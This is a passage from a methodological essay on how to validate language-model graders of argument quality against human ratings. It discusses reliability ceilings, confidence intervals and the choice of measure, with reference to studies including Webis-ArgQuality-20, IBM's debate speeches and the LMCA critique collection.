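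These losses are partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced human labels. The researchers had to assume how often human raters would have accepted another label, and they varied that rate over the range they had found in the models. The experiments therefore show that using forced labels to select a grader can lead to a poor choice, but not how often it does.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, raters can mark every label they find reasonable. When forced labels already existed, collecting both a forced label and all reasonable labels for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the experiments. With forced labels alone, comparing the full distribution of human labels with the grader's usually worked better than comparing the most common labels.

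The framework covers only scores with separate levels, not continuous ones. For critiques scored from 0 to 1, raters could perhaps give a range instead of a number, but the experiments did not test that.

### Arguments on which people disagree

Model graders agree less with people on items where people disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five annotators rate each of about 30,000 machine-written replies in a conversation, then compared model graders' scores with the score that most annotators chose.

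| Annotators who chose the winning score | Agreement of a grader using five levels | Agreement of a yes/no grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The table alone doesn't prove that graders judge disputed items worse, though Subasic and colleagues may well be right to conclude that human disagreement is a measure of difficulty. The winning score is less reliable when the vote is split. If a grader is right 93% of the time and a yes/no label is right 80% of the time, the two would agree in only 76% of cases, so label noise alone could produce a fall of this size. The unanimous group probably also contains many easy items, because annotators agreed most on replies that the researchers had picked at random or lightly reworded from the human original.

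Comparing graders with individual humans has the opposite effect and makes the graders look better than they are. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that one overall correlation can hide a grader's errors, and they split items by how uncertain the human labels are. According to Narayanan's summary, they found that comparison with human–human agreement overrates the grader on uncertain items. The attenuation formula predicts this, since noise lowers the agreement between two humans more than the agreement between a human and a consistent grader. Validation studies should therefore report results for disputed and undisputed arguments separately, each with its own ceiling.

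Leaving out the disputed arguments would make the human scores less noisy but the test less relevant, because in philosophy the arguments that competent readers disagree about are often the ones people want graded.

### How many arguments, and which ones

Even with perfect human scores, a correlation from a small sample is imprecise. The usual 95% interval for Pearson's *r* comes from Fisher's transformation:

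$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For *r* = 0.70 on 50 arguments, *z* is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.146. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.82. With 200 arguments, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.76. Correcting for rater noise widens the interval. If the ceiling is 0.89, the corrected correlation for the 50 arguments is 0.78, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.92. This interval does not include the uncertainty in the ceiling.

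The formula assumes that arguments are independent, but critiques of the same position are not, because a grader that misreads the position may misjudge all of them. Pairs are even less independent, because each critique appears in several. Ten positions with five critiques each make 100 within-position pairs, and one badly misjudged critique can cause errors in four of them. If the overall pairwise accuracy is 0.80, treating the pairs as 100 independent trials gives a margin of about ±0.08. If the accuracy varies between positions with a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin based on ten positions is ±0.14.

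Resampling by position, known as a cluster bootstrap, accounts for this. Researchers draw positions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original collection, keep all the critiques of each position drawn, and recompute the measure. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Narayanan resampled source articles 2,000 times in this way. With only ten positions, the intervals tend to be too narrow, so adding positions usually improves a test more than adding critiques to existing ones.

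A comparison of two graders needs an interval for the difference between them. Suppose their weighted pairwise ranking errors are 0.08 and 0.10, averaged over 100 positions, and each grader's error varies between positions with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the graders were tested on different positions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, so it is unclear which one is better. If they were tested on the same positions and their errors correlate at 0.8, because both make larger errors on the same ones, the interval is 0.01 to 0.03. Researchers can get this narrower interval by repeatedly resampling the positions, using the same resample for both graders, and recording the difference each time. Checking whether the graders' separate intervals overlap ignores the correlation between their errors.

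Resampling positions estimates how much a result would change with new positions but the same raters. Changing the raters can have a far larger effect. When crowdworkers replaced experts in rating the coherence of the SummEval summaries, the same grader's correlation with the human scores fell from 0.57 to 0.03.

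## Agreement studies on everyday arguments and debate speeches

Researchers have tested graders mostly on arguments about familiar controversies, such as fuel taxes or social media. Most of the human ratings come from crowdworkers recruited online and paid by the task. The level of agreement among these raters limits how well any grader can match them.

### How far people agree

Three experts scored debate-website arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, rating each text on fifteen dimensions: overall quality, the three main dimensions and eleven narrower qualities such as clarity. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. If alpha is taken as the reliability of a single expert, the highest correlation a grader can be expected to reach with the three-expert average is about 0.72 for emotional appeal and 0.87 for overall quality.

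According to *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), experts find the task hard, and crowdworkers seem to do it about as well as experts do. Other researchers have since collected more ratings of the same texts, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* lists these ratings alongside the original collection.

Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych (2016) asked people the simpler question of which of two arguments is more convincing. Their collection has about 1,000 arguments and 16,000 pairs. They turned the choices into a ranking with a variant of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

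For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), IBM researchers collected ratings of 5,300 individual arguments and separately had people compare 14,000 pairs. They told raters to imagine using the argument, word for word, in a persuasive speech. They expected this instruction to make raters favour efficient phrasing and penalise obvious mistakes such as typing errors.

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) introduced IBM's larger collection of 30,497 arguments, which crowdworkers wrote for or against 71 proposals. Raters judged whether someone preparing a speech would be likely to use each argument as it stood, and the researchers compared two ways of turning these judgments into scores. Such a score depends on how many people would accept an argument rather than how good they think it is. An argument that four out of five raters find barely usable can therefore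 score about the same as one that four out of five find excellent.

Filtering a collection for later use can also change what a test on it measures. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) includes several thousand of the IBM arguments, but only those that at least half of the crowdworkers considered high quality. The filter did no harm there because the dataset was meant for studying values. A grader of argument quality would probably show a lower correlation with human ratings on this subset, because the filter narrows the range of scores.

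Webis-ArgQuality-20, the collection that Ocampo and colleagues used, has no measured human agreement. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, describe argument quality as difficult to measure reliably and propose a cheaper way to collect comparisons. Only one crowdworker judged each of the collection's 13,952 pairs on each of the three main dimensions. The only check on the raters was that earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work, which doesn't show whether a second worker would have chosen the same argument.

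Agreement on pairs can be low even among experts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read 180 pairs of model-written legal arguments, each pair defending the same side of a case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 63%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. If the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors, each picked the more persuasive argument in about 67% of pairs, so even a perfect grader would match either expert only that often.

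### Twelve graders on pairs of short arguments

Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on all the pairs in Webis-ArgQuality-20, where each argument appears in about 22 comparisons per dimension. For each pair and dimension, a model answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The researchers compared these labels with the crowdworkers' labels. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each set of labels and correlated the resulting scores.

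They also tried three prompts: a bare question, the same question with three labelled examples from the topic, and a version that listed the criteria for the dimension. Llama-70B, a Meta model from 2024, did best with the labelled examples. The table shows averages over the three dimensions. Its fourth column gives kappa, calculated with the usual formula from the published agreement and label frequencies.

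| Grader | Raw agreement | Published kappa | Standard kappa | Pearson's *r* | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with examples | 53% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, bare question | 51% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-22B, bare question | 43% | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, bare question | 27% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Always choosing A | 47% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
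| Choosing at random | 36% | 0.29 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Ocampo and colleagues describe their best kappa, 0.493, as moderate agreement, but this cannot be the standard kappa. A program that always chooses A gets 0.43 and a random one gets 0.29, but both should get about 0. The published values for Llama-70B imply a chance agreement of about 7%, which is impossible with these labels because even a grader that called every pair a tie would match at least 14% of the human labels. The standard formula gives a kappa of about 0.19. Even this may be too high, since the published agreement for always choosing A is about four points above the share of pairs in which people chose A.

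The remaining differences between Llama-70B's results arise mostly because the measures use different scales. People called about 16% of pairs ties and Llama-70B only about 2%, so it had to miss most of the ties. On rhetorical quality, it matched the human choice in about 64% of the pairs where the crowdworker had a preference. Its tau for rhetorical scores was 0.333, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Its rho was 0.488, and rho is usually about one and a half times tau when the correlation is moderate. A reader who sees only the 0.488 could judge the grader quite differently from one who sees only the 53%.

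The published errors add nothing to the correlations. They fit scores that the researchers had rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, in which case the root of the mean squared error depends only on *r*:

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)} = \sqrt{2(1-0.473)} = 1.027.$$

This is exactly the published value for Llama-70B. The best of the 12 graders does slightly worse than giving every argument the average score, which would have an error of 1.

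Raw agreement and the published kappa both favor Mistral-22B over Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B is the better grader of the two. Mistral-22B chose B in about 90% of pairs. Because people chose B in about 41%, it agreed with them fairly often without telling good arguments from bad, and the Bradley-Terry scores built from its choices were useless. Mistral-7B called a tie in more than half of the pairs on every dimension, and in 81% for logical quality. This made its raw agreement very low, but the few preferences it did express contained some information.

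### What the missing human baseline prevents

Ocampo and colleagues conclude that models do not yet reach human-level performance on this task. Their data cannot show whether this is true, because no second person judged the same pairs. An accuracy of 64% would be poor if two crowdworkers usually agreed, but very good if they agreed as rarely as the two legal experts did.

Scores from Qwen2.5-72B correlate at 0.83 with those from Llama-70B, but each model correlates at less than 0.48 with the human scores. The human scores may be very noisy. If the two models' errors were independent, each model would correlate at about 0.91 with the quality they both measure, and noise in the human scores would limit any grader's correlation with them to about 0.51. Both models would then be excellent graders. Alternatively, the human scores may be reliable and the models may share a bias that people don't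 have, perhaps toward a certain style. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that models that differ from Llama-70B may have captured complementary parts of argument quality, but this is also hard to test without knowing how noisy the human scores are.

Researchers could recover part of the baseline from the existing data by randomly splitting each topic's comparisons into two halves, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each half and correlating the two sets of scores. The Spearman-Brown formula would then estimate the reliability of scores fitted to all the comparisons, which would set a ceiling for *r*. This would still not show how often two people agree on the same pair, so the 53% would remain hard to interpret.

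### Debate speeches with fifteen raters each

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had much better reference scores. It used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging 614 words, which IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, its automatic debating system. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech to support the topic. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches. Project Debater and several simpler programs produced the other 479, some by stringing together arguments that people had written.

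Averaging fifteen ratings removes most of the noise. Even if a single annotator had a reliability of only 0.2, the average would have a reliability of 0.79 and a correlation ceiling of 0.89.

Sternlicht and colleagues compared 23 models with the annotators in two ways. First, they calculated weighted kappa for each pair of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced each member of the pair in turn with a model and recalculated kappa. Some models agreed with the remaining annotators as well as the human annotators had agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B agreed more closely. Qwen-72B could still be well short of the highest agreement possible, as could any grader that beats a single rater.

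For the second comparison, they correlated each model's scores with the fifteen-rater averages over all the speeches. They used tau-c, a version of Kendall's tau for scales with different numbers of levels:

$$\tau_c = \frac{2m(c-d)}{n^2(m-1)},$$

where *c* and *d* count concordant and discordant pairs as before, *n* is the number of speeches, and *m* is the number of levels on the shorter scale, normally five here. Sternlicht and colleagues consider this measure more robust, because few annotators had rated many of the same speeches.

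Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did badly on both kappa and tau. Among larger models, the two measures sometimes produced different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B had a higher kappa than GPT-4o, which is a considerably stronger model in general. A good general-purpose model isn't always a good grader. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, did poorly even on tau.

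The disagreement arises mainly because the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, which lowers their kappa but does not in itself lower their tau. Tau-c does depend somewhat on the distribution of scores, though. A grader that orders all the speeches correctly reaches 1 only if it uses all five levels equally often. If it gives half of the speeches the lowest score and spreads the rest as 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% over the higher levels, it reaches only about 0.84. This may partly explain why severe graders appear weak on tau.

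Qwen-72B was also harsher on some groups of speeches than others. It gave human debaters an average of about 4, close to the annotators' average, but gave speeches from the 2019 language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. Subtracting a constant can't correct this because the difference varies between groups. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models exaggerate the gap between good and bad groups of speeches, and that averaging over many annotators smooths out extreme scores. The second suggestion does not explain the low GPT-2 average, since averaging over annotators narrows the spread of scores but leaves a group's mean unchanged.

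The annotators may have been generous. One GPT-2 speech in favour of a fuel tax argues that states should tax fuel to recoup the cost of fuel, then says the tax will reduce that cost and concludes that it will save the state money. An average grade for speeches like this is hard to defend. The grader's lower scores look more accurate on these speeches, although disagreement with fifteen people is usually evidence against a grader.

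The mix of sources also makes the ranking easier than it appears. Each topic has about two human speeches and six from programs of very different quality, so a grader can order many of them by recognising how they were produced. Sternlicht and colleagues found that larger Qwen models ranked the sources more like people did. Calculating tau for the 152 human speeches alone would show whether a grader can tell competent speakers apart, which is closer to the task of comparing serious critiques.

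When a model's answer did not follow the required format, the researchers recorded a score of −1, which is lower than any real grade. Asking for a short justification before the score slightly improved most of the larger models but made some small ones worse, probably in part because they broke the format more often. Combining the scores of three weak graders helped a little, while combining strong ones made no difference.

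Sternlicht and colleagues then used their best graders to compare the human speeches with 152 new ones by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. All five graders preferred GPT-4.1, including two from other companies, whose preference would not be explained by a bias towards their own style. But no people rated the new speeches, and the validation had covered only older, clumsier machine prose. The human speeches were also transcripts of spoken English, with repeated words and false starts, while GPT-4.1 wrote polished text. GPT-4.1's speeches may well be better, but the graders' agreement with people on the older speeches is weak evidence for this.

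### Political position on *Question Time*

Agreement figures from different tasks are easily mixed up. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used 23,228 arguments from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They asked 22 models to place each argument on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing), or to mark it as having no political content. The models judged political position, so even perfect agreement would not show that they can recognise a good argument.

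The abstract reports an alpha of 0.578 between people and models on single arguments, and of 0.86 on rankings. The detailed results attach the first number to something else:

| Who was compared | Task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with each other | Is the argument political? All 1,000 arguments | 0.31 |
| Models with each other | The same, for 800 arguments on which models were confident | 0.58 |
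| Models with the human majority | The same 800 arguments | 0.42 (median) |
| People asked "which is more left-wing?" with people asked "which is more right-wing?" | Ranking 100 political arguments | 0.89 |
| Single models with all the human choices | The same ranking | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Best single model with the human choices | Ranking from pairs on which people and models were confident | 0.86 |

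The 0.578 therefore measures agreement among models on whether an argument is political at all. People did not rate individual arguments on the 0–100 scale, so the study has no human–model alpha for those scores.

Median agreement between models and people was 0.42, higher than the 0.31 among the crowdworkers, but this does not show that the models judge arguments better than people do. Robinson and colleagues compared the models with the majority of three labels, which is less noisy than a single label. They also selected the 800 arguments because the models were confident about them. On the other 200, where the models were unsure, agreement with people was below chance.

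For the ranking, the researchers chose 100 arguments that all three crowdworkers had called political, spread across the range of positions the models had predicted. 936 crowdworkers then compared 934 pairs of these arguments. For each pair, three people chose the more left-wing argument and three others chose the more right-wing one. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting order with that from the models' scores.

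When two rankings cover the same 100 arguments without ties, alpha for ordered data is almost exactly Spearman's rho, because both rankings use each rank once and so have no difference in overall level to penalise. The 0.86 is therefore effectively a rank correlation, while the alphas for political content measure exact matches between yes/no labels. These figures can't be meaningfully compared, just as a tau of 0.33 can't be meaningfully compared with an *r* of 0.47.

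Robinson and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that people judge arguments better by comparing them than by assessing them one at a time. This may be true, but their two tasks also differ in the question, the choice of arguments and the amount of data. Each argument's place in the human ranking rests on about 110 individual choices, while each label for political content rests on three. All three people comparing a pair gave the same answer on only 28% of pairs when asked about the left and 22.5% when asked about the right, though about a third of the pairs were deliberately hard, with both arguments drawn from the same tenth of the scale. In the simpler yes/no task, 48.5% of arguments received three identical labels.

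Choosing the confident pairs also affects the result. The best model on these pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 0.86 on them, up from 0.73 on all pairs, while the average of all 22 models fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku's macro F1 on the same confident pairs was only 0.48, below the 0.5 that random guessing gets in this study. Macro F1 calculates a score for each of the two possible answers and averages them. The model's macro F1 was low probably because nearly all the confident pairs had the same correct answer, so missing the few exceptions halved it.

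### Short texts, lay raters and persuasion

These three studies tested no grader released after mid-2025, so their coefficients are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The limits of the collections also apply to newer models.

Most of the arguments in Webis-ArgQuality-20 are a few sentences long, and Ocampo and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to essays. Ivanova and colleagues cite two teams who found that annotation quality fell as texts got longer, but a third who found better judgments of longer arguments. In another collection, the best-rated arguments had between 210 and 270 characters. Long debates seem to be harder for models. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) found lower rank correlations in debates with 33 or 39 arguments than in one with 11, although they compared the models with a formula based on which arguments support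 or attack which, not with human ratings.

Grading short arguments also requires much less reading than grading a critique of an essay, where the grader has to determine what the position claims and whether the objection applies to it. The prompts of Ocampo and colleagues included the two arguments but not the debate topic, so the models had to infer what each argument was meant to support. A model could do well on this test and still misread the position that a critique addresses.

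If the aim is to predict which argument will appeal to a general audience, a sample of that audience is a better reference than three philosophers. Ordinary readers' judgments are less useful for finding a subtle mistake in an argument that reads well. Almost all of the 32 collections that Ivanova and colleagues examined are in English, which also narrows the audience they represent.

Persuasiveness and soundness are hard to separate in these ratings. IBM's researchers found that effectiveness and relevance to the wider debate, but not cogency, were the dimensions most indicative of overall quality in their larger collection. Ivanova and colleagues also cite an experiment with Toulmin's model, a scheme for laying out an argument's claim, evidence and assumptions. Arguments built on the scheme were less clear, and readers were much less inclined to agree with them. A grader that rewarded careful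 structure could match such readers' judgments less closely.

Asking about logic separately may not solve this. Llama-70B's correlations with the human scores were almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, at 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. Apart from their examples, the three prompts differed by one word. Llama-70B may be equally good at judging all three, or its judgments and the crowdworkers' may both have reflected a general impression each time. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether Llama-70B's choices about logic match people's choices about logic better than people's choices about rhetoric.

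Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A grader that picks the second argument nine times out of ten, as Mistral-22B did, is unfit for comparing pairs in any field. Close agreement with crowdworkers shows that a grader can predict a lay audience's preferences, but it still needs to be tested on arguments where the more appealingly written objection is not the sounder one.

Even predicting persuasion depends on the audience. In the legal study, models acting as judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert ranked GPT-4o last. This suggests that the models responded to features of the arguments that the experts did not consider important. The models and both experts ranked GPT-5.1 first, although the experts had barely agreed on individual pairs. Averaging over many pairs can thus identify the best author even when single verdicts are close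 to random.

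## Conceptual arguments rated by experts

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the collection that contains the Aunt Dahlia critiques, is used in the most thorough test of whether a grader can tell a sound objection from one that merely reads well. Its raters are researchers who work on conceptual questions, and they typically spend 5 to 15 minutes on even a short position and critique.

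The LMCA paper by Cooper and colleagues, dated September 2025 but posted only in July 2026, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The detailed evidence on measures and raters comes from the earlier version, so the best grader tested there is GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

### How the collection came together

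Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and models wrote most of the text of 68. The rest came from the researchers or from existing datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To select these, the researchers generated a large number of critiques, had their best graders score all of them, and looked for ones on which the graders disagreed. They also added some that the graders had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. They made the final choice by hand, aiming for a varied and interesting set.

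Except in some early ratings, raters did not see who or what had written a critique, but it is often obvious when a model wrote the text. Of the six raters, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active, rated 211.

When two raters gave very different scores, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, could add a new rating and explain the change. The original rating remains in the collection. Cooper also rechecked her scores that differed most from those of the strongest model graders.

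### The seven scores

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique says is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can work out exactly what the critique argues |
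| Dead weight | The whole text is irrelevant or empty (so 0 is best) |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

The rubric defines centrality and strength as proportional losses of belief. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, is the share of belief in Z that the critique removes.

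The division between the two factors is often arbitrary. One position in the collection praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique replies that voters must still think strategically about where to stop approving. Four experts rated it as follows:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
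|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Raters 2 and 3 differ by 0.39 on strength but by only about 0.04 on the product of strength and centrality. They agree on how much the critique damages the position but disagree on which claim it attacks. A grader checked on strength alone could match one rater's score almost exactly and still be far from the other's. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements about strength or centrality separately, and they use only the product in their measures.

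The rubric also covers cases that reasonable readers might judge differently. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one, the critique should get a very low score. If a critique makes one correct argument and nine wrong ones, the wrong ones lower its correctness but not the strength of the correct argument. Raters call a point "priced in" if anyone who held the position would obviously know it already, and such a point counts for little.

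In the ranking test, the models received the guidance for the overall score but not the rest of the rubric. They were not shown, for example, the rule against giving partial credit for refuting one of two readings. Some of the measured error may therefore come from missing instructions rather than poor reasoning.

### Two measures for one collection

The paper says its authors are not yet sure which measure is best. They avoid squared error, on which most models did worse than a constant guess. Instead, they report the weighted pairwise ranking error to assess order and what they call a custom weighted loss to assess the scores themselves.

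The custom loss adds up absolute errors. If Δ is the absolute difference between the human's score and the grader's, the loss for a critique is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}.$$

If the human scored clarity below 0.5, it becomes

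$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}.$$

Opus 4 made a mistake about Aunt Dahlia when grading the failing critique. Cooper gave the critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. They agreed on the other four dimensions, and both gave it 1 for centrality. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, about three times the model's average of 0.242.

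The overall score and the product together carry 70% of the weight in the loss, and under the rubric, raters should start from the product when choosing an overall score. The loss therefore counts nearly the same judgment twice. The weight on clarity also jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 when the human's clarity score falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

The paper's formula for the ranking error has a mistake in how it treats ties. When the grader gives two critiques the same score, the printed formula sets the loss to half the difference between the *grader's* scores, which is always zero. A program that gave every critique 0.5 would therefore get a perfect result. The loss should be half the difference between the *human* scores, as the paper's own example shows, where a tie between critiques that humans scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.01.

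### How the choice reorders graders

Cooper and colleagues tested 28 models on both measures. The table gives six of them, with each one's place among the 28 in brackets.

| Grader | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 (1) | 0.211 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 (3) | 0.222 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 (11) | 0.319 (13) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 (12) | 0.375 (23) |
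| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 (22) | 0.312 (11) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 (28) | 0.358 (18) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash does worse than Flash-Lite on the custom measure, even though Flash-Lite's ordering is at chance level. This is part of a wider pattern, as GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, shows nearly the reverse of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. Its ordering is close to random guessing (0.173), but its custom loss is slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

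Both measures put the same ten models in the top ten and rank GPT-5 first. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is about 0.85 for all 28 models, but only about 0.45 for the 18 outside the top ten. Someone who can afford the best grader can therefore use either measure to find it, but someone choosing among cheap models, perhaps to score thousands of critiques, could easily pick the wrong one.

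The custom loss separates models more sharply than the ranking error does. The gap between the best and worst models is about 17 times the typical margin of error on the custom loss, but only about five times on the ranking error. Part of that extra separation doesn't help anyone who only needs a ranking, because the custom loss also measures how generously each model grades.

Extra reasoning made little difference in these tests. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, and the average improvement was about 0.001. Their best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to grading arguments.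 But the prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between more reasoning and less. Including rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some mistakes.

### How closely the experts agree

These errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts disagree with each other. Three experts rated more than 100 critiques that Cooper had also rated. The next table compares their custom loss with GPT-5's on the same critiques, using Cooper's first ratings as the reference.

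| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Each expert's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, by about a quarter to a third. Both columns include Cooper's own mistakes, so neither a person nor a model could be expected to reach zero difference.

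In a separate test of how much of the disagreement was error, experts rated 52 critiques of 19 positions, drawn at random from the collection. Four of them rated all 52, and two more rated 43 and 23. The raters then discussed their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a score only for reasons concerning the argument itself, not merely because the others disagreed.

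| Compared with the average final score | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|
| Single experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Single experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison somewhat favours the experts, since each expert's final scores are part of the average. Leaving out an expert's own scores would increase the distances after discussion by roughly a fifth to a third, to about 0.09 at most, which is still little more than half of GPT-5's. The experts' lead before discussion is less certain. On the smaller set that all six had rated, the least accurate expert's initial distance was 0.149, with a wide margin of error, compared with 0.153 for GPT-5.

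Part of GPT-5's apparent error came from errors in the human scores. Its loss was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings of the test critiques but 0.169 against the average final scores. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from that average, and her ratings after double-checking, but before any discussion, were 0.077 away. Rechecking by the same person therefore removed more than a third of the distance, which makes it a cheap alternative to hiring more raters. Cooper could see the best model graders' verdicts while she rechecked, but her impression was that they contributed little beyond what rechecking alone would have done.

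The ranking error was too noisy on this sample to support a conclusion. The experts' initial scores had errors between 0.007 and 0.024 against the final average. GPT-5's error was 0.068 ± 0.07, a range that includes zero, as one might expect with only 19 positions.

### What discussion could not settle

Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Most had arisen because raters interpreted the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps in correctness ratings often came simply from bad estimates of the share of true claims and were easy to fix.

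Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's readings implausible. Another was about the critique about being unfree to walk, which depends on the reader's intuition.

The third disagreement was about whether the position had already taken the objection into account. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if housing quotas fail. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it. All four experts gave the critique a centrality of 1, but their overall scores were 0.45, 0.13, 0.70 and 0.40. The critique may add nothing, since anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choice of home. But it may also be the most serious objection to the plan, and it appears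 nowhere in the position. A grader could reasonably defend any of the four scores.

Background knowledge causes a similar difficulty. One position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. The critique seems fairly strong at first, because many people find such views intuitive, but weaker to a rater who considers the known objections to them. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two assessments but did not always agree on how. Longer positions that state their assumptions would reduce this problem and give the grader the same information as the rater.

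### The move to a correlation

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with collaborators at Anthropic, gave the larger version of LMCA 60% of the weight in a Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% goes to ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The last 20% goes to DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

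LMCA scores on the index's leaderboard are now correlations with the average expert rating (Pearson's *r*, multiplied by 100) rather than either of the paper's measures. Epoch AI charts these same correlations. The paper had already mentioned *r* as one way to refine a plain count of ordering errors.

With this change, how generously a model grades overall no longer affects its score, which removes the main fault of the custom loss. Positions with a single critique now count as well. The ranking error could not include them, and they made up 163 of the 442 positions in the earlier version.

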